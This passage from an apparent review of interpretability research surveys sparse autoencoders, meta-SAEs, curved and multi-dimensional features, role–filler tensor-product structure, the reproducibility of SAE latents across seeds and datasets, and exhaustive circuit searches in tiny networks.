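Readers of the forum post raised related doubts. One suggested that a small, lossy meta-SAE could work even on an ideal dictionary, as long as it could ignore some rare properties with little added error. The same reader also wanted a mathematical definition of an atomic latent. Another participant replied that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. That standard is so strict that it would count "cat" and "happy" as non-atomic merely because their directions overlap, even though the network can tell them apart perfectly.

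Another comment concerned how often each latent is active. An ordinary SAE learns from text, so common concepts have more influence on its dictionary. The meta-SAE gives every latent's direction equal weight, however often the latent is active. It should therefore describe rare concepts more finely, and common ones more coarsely, than an ordinary SAE does. Neither weighting is obviously right for finding basic parts, and a different weighting would probably produce different parts.

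In another experiment, the team trained a meta-SAE on eight dictionaries at once. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" used a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it had split into several latents, most of which combined that meta-latent with others, such as one for verbs at the start of a sentence. Bart and colleagues suspected that this apparent pattern of a simple part gaining additions came mostly from the meta-SAE's training data, because directions from small dictionaries have close copies in the larger ones and so appear more often.

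Evidence that GPT-2 uses the pieces would be more persuasive, and the forum post describes a small experiment that tests for this. GPT-2 has separate latents for Tokyo and Paris. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris one makes the model place Tokyo in France and in Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. The researchers changed only the language and currency by removing three meta-latents from the Tokyo latent (cities, names starting with "T", and Japan) and adding one for Romance languages.

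After the researchers removed the meta-latent for Japan, the model still placed Tokyo in Japan, but it rated "Japan" less than three times as likely as "France", down from about 330 times. A meta-latent for words containing "-us" could make the model place Tokyo in France, which the researchers found unsatisfying as an explanation. They tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents and managed to change four of the 15 possible sets of attributes. Because they made so many attempts on one pair of cities, some of the successes could be luck.

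Chanin and colleagues' experiment on the word "short" is a better template for such tests, because it showed that the network used one component of a latent, the direction for the letter S. Nobody has run a similar experiment on the Germany component of an Einstein latent.

Bart and colleagues did not claim to have found the true atoms, and thought meta-latents might be no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. They also raised a philosophical difficulty. On one view, a complex concept literally contains simpler ones, while on another it is connected to them by inference, as "Einstein" leads to "physicist". If latents are like concepts of the second kind, they form a network of relations that can be circular, and following them may never lead to a lowest level.

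### Features that need several dimensions

So far, every candidate for an atom has been a single direction, but some features may need two or more directions that can't be interpreted separately. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), define a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no choice of axes separates it into lower-dimensional features that either vary independently or do not occur together.

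Each half of the definition excludes a different case. Two axes would be two separate features if one represented politeness and the other temperature, and the two varied independently. They would also be separate if one were for French poetry and the other for computer code, and each text used only one of them.

The days of the week are the standard example of a feature that passes. Leask and colleagues recount that the 2024 study found a group of latents in a GPT-2 SAE that together arrange the names of the days in a cycle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first number is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two are not independent. Both numbers are also nonzero on every day except Monday. Rotating the axes changes the numbers but does not separate the feature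 into two.

Neither axis means anything by itself. If a network had such a circle, an explanation could treat the whole circle as one part, and the directions would be arbitrary coordinates for it. There could still be a lowest level of parts, but those parts would no longer be directions.

Later work found many more curved features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B for words and phrases that differed mainly in one respect, such as age, temperature, date or colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together. Colours formed a bowl-like surface, with hue changing around the bowl.

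The researchers also moved activations gradually from one average position to another, such as from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", and the model's answers changed smoothly. This suggests that later layers use the shape, whereas the meta-SAE experiments did not show that later layers use most of their pieces. Bhalla and colleagues call these shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. They admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because it is still unclear whether real activations fit the strict definition.

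Their theory replaces each direction in the linear representation hypothesis with a manifold. An activation is then a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. The older hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They use the theory as a model to reason with and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

Curved features also explain why adding a single latent to an activation can have odd effects. On the weekday circle, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding its direction to Monday's gives about (0.10, 0.43), which matches no day because it is well inside the circle, at an angle midway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

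### Why a curve has no smallest piece

An SAE can describe a circle in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of latents as coordinates for the plane containing the circle, or it can use different latents for different stretches of the circle. The second method has no natural stopping point, because each stretch can always be divided among more latents.

Suppose an SAE has n directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The common sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the latent values. Averaged over the circle, that sum is

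tan(π/n) / (π/n).

This is 1.27 with 4 directions, 1.05 with 8, and 1.006 with 24. It keeps falling toward 1 without reaching it, so a larger dictionary always gives a slightly lower penalty. Each latent's stretch of the circle can be divided again, with no natural stopping point.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. The total loss kept falling slightly as the latents covered the circle more finely, and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

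Days of the week are an exception because there are only seven, so seven latents can each match one day exactly and an eighth would add nothing. Age, temperature and hue have no finite list of values. A dictionary for them stops growing when the data become too sparse or when another latent would help too little to matter, and both limits depend on the researcher's choices. If no place along the curve is a better place to cut than any other, Simon's point about boundaries applies, and each choice of cuts gives different units.

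This is a problem only if stretches of the curve count as parts. A thermometer can show any temperature in its range without a separate part for each one. A temperature feature in a network could likewise be a single part with a continuous range of states. SAEs that tile it would represent those states as separate parts, which would look to researchers like endless feature splitting.

If tiling is common, it could also hide other features. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of sharing out latents. If every feature is either present or absent, the best use of N latents is one for each of the N most common features. A curve changes this because giving it more latents keeps lowering the cost. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the cost of a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. When β is less than α, the number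 of features found grows only in proportion to

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 40 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve and every other feature was either present or absent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented the curve.

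Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature, which feature absorption violates, and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs did not tile the circle, and the loss levelled off early. If real features vary in strength like this, tiling may be a minor problem.

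Bhalla and colleagues found behavior between the two extremes. In artificial data made from known manifolds, an SAE with 512 latents captured each manifold with a compact group when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups. With more, many redundant latents responded to each point, which the researchers call dilution. SAEs for real language models also mixed the two methods, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times.

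They could still recover the manifolds afterwards by looking for groups of latents whose on–off patterns were strongly linked. Latents for different stretches of one curve tend not to be active together, so they looked for negative links as well as positive ones. Similarity of direction alone was sometimes not enough to find the groups. The meta-SAE uses only directions, so it could miss such relationships.

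### Blocks of directions

Researchers can also build dictionaries whose entries have several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks and rebuild each activation from a few blocks. A common method for making blocks sparse penalises the Euclidean length of each block's vector of values instead of the sum of those values. On a circle of radius 1, that length is 1 at every point, so a block of two perpendicular directions already has the lowest possible penalty, and dividing the circle among more latents would not reduce it.

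Three versions of the method described the activations of vision models more compactly than dictionaries of single directions did. The recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. One block represented faces, with the eyes and the nose in different regions.

Blocks give a more compact description, which is a good reason to prefer them, but compactness doesn't show that a block is indivisible. The face block could be a single surface that the network uses as a whole, or it could combine distinct features for eyes and noses that a better method would separate. Engels and colleagues' definition would help here, since applying it means checking whether the block's contents vary independently or occur separately. Blocks also make uniqueness easier to achieve in one respect, because two researchers who choose different axes inside the same block have still found the same part.

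### Curves made from atomic features

Peng and colleagues deny that curves are evidence against atomic features. If their postulate is correct, the feature strengths z(x) contain all the information in an activation, so any curve in the activations should be visible in the strengths alone.

They tested this on the largest dictionary for the Gemini embedding model. For dates, they embedded all 366 days of the year, such as "February 29", and picked out twelve latents related to months. For colours, they embedded the six-character web codes for 374 bright colours and picked out eight latents. In both cases, they used only the latents' values, not their directions, and recovered a curve similar to the one in the original embeddings.

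The curve can therefore come from which features are active together rather than from how their directions are arranged. If each month's latent responded only to its own month, and equally strongly each time, all twelve months would be equally far apart, with no order. A year-long curve appears if neighbouring months' latents are partly active together. The colour latents also responded to paintings and to colour words in several languages, which suggests that they represent more than patterns in the codes.

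This shows that a few latents can trace a curve. Bhalla and colleagues would agree, since tiling predicts it too. The disagreement is over whether the twelve latents are the parts or just one way of dividing a continuous part. Months have names, so it is natural to divide dates into twelve, but there is no obvious reason to divide hue into eight. The researchers also chose the latents and the range of colours by inspecting the results.

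Their uniqueness theorem can't resolve this for dates alone, because it requires every set of K features to occur together, and a single date would not strongly activate both "January" and "July". A larger dictionary would provide better evidence. The eight colour latents would look like atoms if they persisted, and like tiles if they split into sixteen narrower ones.

### Roles and fillers

All the decompositions above rebuild a whole by adding its parts. Addition ignores order, so if a network represented a sentence as the sum of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. A system must also represent which word has which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

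McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each word is a filler, each position is a role, and both have their own vectors. Multiplying every number in the filler vector f by every number in the role vector r gives the tensor product, f ⊗ r. The network adds up these products, and may then stretch, rotate or shift the result:

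W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, W and b:

- Cats as subject is (1, 1, 2, 2) and dogs as object is (3, −3, 1, −1). The sum is (4, −2, 3, 1).
- Dogs as subject is (3, 3, 1, 1) and cats as object is (1, −1, 2, −2). The sum is (4, 2, 3, −1).

The two sentences now differ, and the subject is easy to recover. Averaging the first two numbers of the first sum gives 1 and averaging the last two gives 2, so the result is (1, 2), or "cats". Doing the same with the second sum gives (3, 1), or "dogs".

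No search for directions that add up could find all of these parts. The two vectors for cats share the component (1, 0, 2, 0), which could be taken for a "cats" direction. Subtracting it from the vector for cats as subject leaves (0, 1, 0, 2). Doing the same for dogs, whose shared component is (3, 0, 1, 0), leaves (0, 3, 0, 1). The subject role's contribution depends on the word that fills it, so there is no single "subject" direction to find. An SAE could give "cats as subject" its own latent, and a meta-SAE might fail to divide that latent into a word and a role even though the network had built the representation from those two parts.

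To look for this structure, McCoy and colleagues trained a formula of this kind to imitate a network's internal vectors. They then replaced the vectors with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Small networks that reversed lists of letters did so at least 99.98% of the time when each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. Roles that counted only from the end, which is more useful for reversing a list, did nearly as well, while roles that counted only from the start did poorly.

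The researchers ran a harder test on the language model GPT-OSS-20b, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced the input's vectors in every layer, except those for wording shared by all the examples. When the roles reflected the task's structure (for example, "adjective describing the object"), the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its usual level on every task.

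They also edited single pairs of roles and fillers. When the model's input was −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its position and added the vector for 8, and the model usually answered −34 instead of −14. They could also move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average. Changing a word usually required editing only that word's vectors, but changing its role also required editing the vectors of other words.

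These results don't rule out that each pair is an atom. A network could have unrelated directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and the sums would work equally well. For the lists of nouns in one experiment, with 300 words and 12 roles, this would take 3,600 directions, whereas separate vectors for words and roles would number only 312.

McCoy and colleagues distinguished the two by leaving some pairs out when they trained the formula. For instance, the training lists might include C in several positions but never third. If the network had an unrelated direction for each pair, the formula could not predict the direction for a missing pair. On a list with three missing pairs, it could then do no better than a random ordering of the three letters, which is right one time in six. The formula did much better than that for nearly every network. The exceptions were one small transformer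 that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic, where the pairs may be atomic or the method may have failed for another reason.

This is stronger evidence of composition than the Einstein decomposition, because the formula predicts vectors for combinations it was not trained on, and edits based on it change the model's answers as expected. However, the researchers had to propose the roles in advance, and a formula with too many roles can fit a network that uses fewer. They also studied what the vectors contain, not how the network computes them, so they don't claim that it ever carries out a tensor product.

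"Cats as subject" pairs a filler, "cats", with a role, "subject". The filler and the role can each be simpler than the pair without being directions that add up to it. The pair could therefore count as atomic if it can only be split into directions that add, but not if its parts can also be combined by multiplication.

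## Whether independent searches find the same parts

If a network has a natural set of parts, researchers who search for them independently should find the same ones. The searches can differ in random starting point, training text, method, or even the network they examine.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out when two SAEs should agree. They compared an SAE trained on a large set of activations with one trained on a random sample of it. As the amount of data grows, the two should learn the same directions if four conditions hold:

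- Both runs have the same training objective.
- Both sets of activations are representative of the same source.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- Only one set of directions is best.

The dispute is over the last condition, that the network has natural parts. But two SAEs may disagree because any of the other conditions failed. For example, training might have stopped at a mediocre solution. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that the network has no natural parts.

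Agreement can mislead too, because it may come from a bias that the searches share. Earlier researchers had matched many latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that all those SAEs had started from the same random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights. Some of the matches therefore probably resulted from the shared initial weights.

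### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Each SAE saw the same activations in the same order.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

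By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

The unshared latents were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

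Agreement rose with longer training and fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active. The amount of data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). Only 2% of the latents in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had strict matches in the reference, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference did, so two SAEs can be about equally accurate while having few parts in common.

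Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The second group shrank with longer training, but levelled off at about 8% of latents after 10 billion tokens.

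Removing these unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, because those were active less often. Many unstable latents responded to surface details of the text. Of their automatically written descriptions, 39% mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable latents.

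The same team checked whether SAEs agree merely because of their own biases. They repeated the training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. The large group of stable latents disappeared, so most of the agreement must depend on something GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions distinguished the two networks less well, because latents from the random network could also get high scores. A convincing description of a latent is therefore weaker evidence that it is a real part than finding the same latent in another SAE.

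### The same subspace with different axes

The directions of the unstable latents occupied a smaller subspace than those of the stable latents, and this subspace was similar across runs. The SAEs seemed to find the same region of activation space but different axes within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data that had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly.

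This result supports two readings of the unstable latents in GPT-2. If the network uses such a subspace as a unit, as it might use the circle of weekdays, the SAEs have found the same part and represent it in different coordinates. But the simulated plane contained 20 separate features, so a network could also have real parts that this kind of search can't pick out, however often researchers repeat it. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable latents may have another cause.

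### Making dictionaries repeatable

Agreement depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among SAEs that penalise the sum of the latent values than among TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the trade-off between this agreement and accuracy. Their comparison includes JumpReLU SAEs, which set each latent below a learned threshold to zero. The table groups SAEs with similar accuracy.

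| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in nearly every run | Latents in almost no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The penalty may produce some of this agreement by selecting among dictionaries that fit about equally well. It pushes every run toward the dictionary with the lowest total activation, whether or not anything in the network favours that dictionary. Dorrell showed that the same penalty favours merging a parent feature with its child, so SAEs trained with it could share the same error.

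Other researchers have tried to make dictionaries repeatable. In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced the Archetypal SAE for vision models. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it reduces instability by anchoring the dictionary's directions to archetypes derived from the data. Other groups have combined several SAEs, put the latents in a fixed order, or trained on text generated by the model itself.

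Such methods are useful when someone needs a reproducible dictionary, but they make agreement between dictionaries less informative. If a method ties every dictionary to the same archetypes, they will tend to match even if many other sets of directions would have worked as well.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried a method that avoids part of this problem. They pooled the latents from several ordinary SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was nearly as accurate as a standard SAE, while a dictionary built from the latents that reappeared least often was much less accurate. This suggests that the repeatable latents can account for most of the layer's activity, although the further training made some of them less repeatable.

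### Different texts and different models

It is easy to get repeatable results from the same data. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, has no random starting point, so it gives essentially the same answer every time. But those directions may change when the data change. If features belong to the model, they should depend less on the choice of text.

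Peng and colleagues tested this on their two embedding models. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia, one without it, and two non-overlapping random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. For PCA, the figure was usually 0% and never more than 15%. Shared patterns in the texts are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the SAEs agree. However, PCA is a weak baseline because its directions must be perpendicular and need not be sparse.

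They also compared the two models, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. The models' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, so they couldn't compare the latents' directions and instead compared when the latents were active across 89 million texts. About 11,000 pairs of latents, or 8% of each dictionary, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in computer code, and milkvetch plants.

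Two models may both represent milkvetches only because texts about these plants have a lot in common, so a shared latent might not be a part of either model's computation. The unmatched latents are equally hard to interpret, because different networks could have different parts.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Reported agreement ranges from 30% to over 90%, partly because researchers count matches differently. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and another has (0.9, 0.44) and (0, 1). If each direction in the first dictionary may match its nearest neighbour in the second, both match (0.9, 0.44), with similarities of 0.90 and 0.98, and agreement is 100%. If each direction can be used only once, the best pairing puts (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1). Their similarity of 0.6 is too low to count as a match, so agreement is 50%.

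This choice made little difference when Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, tried both rules. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match, while Peng and colleagues compare only decoder directions. That stricter requirement probably explains some of the difference in their results. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows two directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced the number of stable latents in every type of SAE.

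Changing the dictionary size has a larger effect than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues trained a second SAE with a new seed at three of their dictionary sizes for the Gemini model. The table compares the share of directions that had a match in the new SAE with the share that persisted in every larger dictionary.

| Latents | Matched with a new seed | Persisted in all larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
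| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At 32,768 latents, agreement was 54.5%, not far from the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia at the same size. The share of matching directions fell as the dictionaries grew, but their number rose from 470 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose wrote that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The counts also fit the view that larger SAEs agree on more features while adding even more that they don't agree on.

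Agreement between seeds is not enough to identify basic parts. In the smallest dictionary, at least 167 of the 512 directions reappeared with a new seed but did not persist in the larger dictionaries. They may be the mixtures that Peng and colleagues call molecules. If a mixture is the best use of a small dictionary, training will tend to produce it whatever the seed.

More common features are also more likely to reappear, as the recovery principle implies. In GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different texts, measuring how common each direction was in the text where it was rarer. By this measure, a randomly chosen matched direction was more common than an unmatched one 84% to 93% of the time. Large dictionaries contain more rare features, so a lower percentage of their latents should match.

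Paulo and Belrose found that the least active latents were the least likely to be shared. Rarity does not explain every unshared latent, though, because they also found a sizeable group of unshared latents that were more active than those shared by all nine SAEs. Subspaces with no preferred axes might account for some of this group.

### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a strong case in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* that networks have basic units. They call these units atoms and define them as directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild every activation, and that overlap so little that no other small combination gives the same activation. They score any proposed set of units on two measures.

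Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the units reproduce. What they call stability is based on the coherence condition, under which a K-sparse sum is unique if no two directions overlap by 1/(2K − 1) or more. Real dictionaries usually fail this condition because of a few bad pairs or a few complicated inputs. Hu and colleagues therefore look for the largest share q for which

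μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1).

A share q of all pairs have an overlap of at most μ_q, and a share q of all inputs use at most K_q units. Suppose 90% of pairs overlap by at most 0.01 and 90% of inputs use at most 40 units. The limit on overlap is then 1/79, or about 0.013, so the dictionary passes at 90%. If the values at 99% are 0.03 and 60, the limit is about 0.008 and the dictionary fails. Its stability is then between 90% and 99%.

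This unusual measure of overlap uses the dictionary itself to fix the scale, because ordinary angles between directions are partly arbitrary. Someone could stretch or skew all of a layer's activations and adjust the next layer to undo the change. The angles would then be different, even though the network would give exactly the same outputs.

By these standards, neurons have low stability but high fidelity, since their contributions add up exactly to a layer's output. Public SAEs are more stable but less faithful. Hu and colleagues' BiJumpReLU SAE keeps a latent only if its value is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. They trained it and several other SAEs on activations from Wikipedia text. The table gives the average scores for two Gemma 2 models, along with those for Gemma Scope, Google's public SAE collection.

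| Dictionary | Fidelity, 2B | Stability, 2B | Fidelity, 9B | Stability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (larger size) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 89.0% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% | 74.3% | 89.5% |
| TopK, 50 active | 88.7% | 39.3% | 87.4% | 49.3% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 99.8% |

The BiJumpReLU SAE had the best average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, which included two image generators. Its stability was always above 98%. More stable dictionaries also tended to have latents with a single clear meaning (rank correlation 0.71 across 40 comparisons).

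The name "stability" is misleading because the score measures whether the units in one dictionary can be told apart, not whether a second search would find the same units. If activations consist of two numbers that vary freely, a dictionary of the horizontal and vertical directions and a dictionary of the two diagonals both score 100%, yet they have no direction in common. Hu and colleagues' scores therefore can't be compared with the percentages from experiments on different seeds.

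The measure also depends heavily on how many latents are active at once. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, would score about 37% with 50 latents active, close to the TopK SAE's 39%, and 99.9% with eight active. A dictionary can therefore score high even if its directions are wrong. The original guarantee of uniqueness also requires every pair to pass, and in a dictionary of 221,000 latents, a score of 99.8% leaves roughly 50 million pairs that may overlap too much.

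High fidelity is more impressive, but the dictionaries were very large for the amount of data. For Gemma 2 2B, each had about 221,000 latents and was trained on 300,000 activations. An SAE with almost as many latents as examples can reconstruct the examples well by devoting latents to very small groups of them. The comparison with Gemma Scope is also uneven, because Google trained those SAEs on different text, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

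They then asked whether the atoms match basic units of human meaning. HowNet is a database in which experts describe words using about 2,500 simple elements of meaning, called sememes. For each of 2,135 sememes, the researchers searched every layer for the atom whose set of words best matched the words experts had labelled with that sememe. They also searched for the best-matching combination of atoms.

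Only about 1% of sememes corresponded almost completely to one atom. Most needed more than six atoms, usually from several layers. Sememes that covered more words needed more atoms. Hu and colleagues concluded that atoms are finer than sememes and combine to form them. On this view, a network's lowest level would lie below the concepts people find simplest.

The experiment's design could have produced much of this pattern. The dictionary for each layer of Gemma 2 2B had about 147,000 latents for 123,000 words and phrases, so it had room for latents that respond to very few words. A sememe with hundreds of words would then need many latents, whatever the network's own units were. The search also added an atom only if it improved the match, so combinations were bound to do well against single atoms. Training the SAEs on far more text, with several seeds, would show whether the same fine-grained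 atoms appear again.

### Redundant latents

A dictionary can also contain the same part more than once. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) includes redundancy among five tests of whether latents can serve as the atomic units of an explanation. The other four are whether the dictionary covers all the concepts of interest, whether each latent has one meaning, whether every latent is active on some input, and whether only a few latents are active on each input.

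Most evaluations give every latent equal weight. Zhang and Wang instead measure a latent's dominance, which is its average share of the total activation on an input. Even in dictionaries with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active ones typically supplied 7.8% of the total, and over 30% in some SAEs. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant latents were harder to interpret than others and more likely to have near-copies. An average over all latents can hide this problem, even though the dominant latents appear in a large share of explanations.

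Redundancy makes seeds harder to compare. If one SAE has three copies of a direction and another has one, a one-to-one pairing leaves two copies unmatched, though both SAEs found the direction. The close agreement between matching rules suggests this does not happen often enough to change the overall percentages much. It could still affect the dominant latents, which matter most.

In their tests, Zhang and Wang assume that researchers have already chosen which concepts to explain and how finely to divide them. They call a unit atomic if an explanation refers to it directly without breaking it down further. This is a pragmatic stopping point for explanation, and a dictionary could reach it without revealing any indivisible part of the network.

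### Exhaustive searches in tiny networks

SAEs may disagree because training fails to find the best solution. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks so small that a computer can check every candidate subnetwork. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true.

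Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another checks that either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. The two give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so a mechanistic explanation should include which one the network uses and where each step takes place.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning subnetworks that compute XOR correctly by themselves, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' actual values. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

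They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where each intermediate step might occur. In each intervention test, they gave a step the value it would have on a different input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. They found that 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

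When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer interpretations, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

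These networks are far simpler than language models, and a network may be able to perform a simple task in unusually many ways. Even so, imperfect training of a search tool cannot explain the result, because the search did not use a trained tool. Several incompatible explanations passed the tests that researchers normally use.

Intervention tests become even weaker if researchers can match an algorithm's steps to activations however they like. Suppose one layer of an XOR network only gives each of the four possible inputs a different activation, and later layers turn these into the right answers. Researchers could label the four activations with the values of "A or B" and "A and B", or with those of "A but not B" and "B but not A". Some interventions require a combination that no input produces, such as "A and B" being true while "A or B" is false, but researchers can assign it to any unused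 activation that leads to the required output. Both algorithms then pass every test, even though the layer may not have carried out the steps of either.

Limiting the mapping in advance, for instance to directions or single neurons, rules out this trick but can still leave many explanations. Méloux and colleagues' 45,500 circuit interpretations all assigned gates to single neurons. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve this problem either, because several explanations could be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

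Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement from the theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. A circuit that computes XOR on its own would no longer qualify if neurons outside it also affected the intact network's output. This requirement, combined with a fixed limit on the mapping, should eliminate many of the rival explanations. Nobody has shown that it would leave only one, and Méloux and colleagues think guaranteeing uniqueness may require assumptions too strong for real networks.

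## Experiments that decompose the weights instead of the activations

One reason to look for a network's parts in its weights is that the weights carry out the computation, while activations are only its results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares activations to a model's thoughts and points out that reading a thought does not immediately explain the computation that produced it.

A second reason to decompose the weights is that an SAE or a transcoder is a new network, usually much wider than the layer it describes, so it can contain structure that the original lacks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues regard feature splitting as one result of this mismatch. If researchers instead divide the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, every combination of pieces is a set of weights that the same network could have had.

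### From whole components to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form a single vector. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, and removing the vector should make no difference on other inputs.

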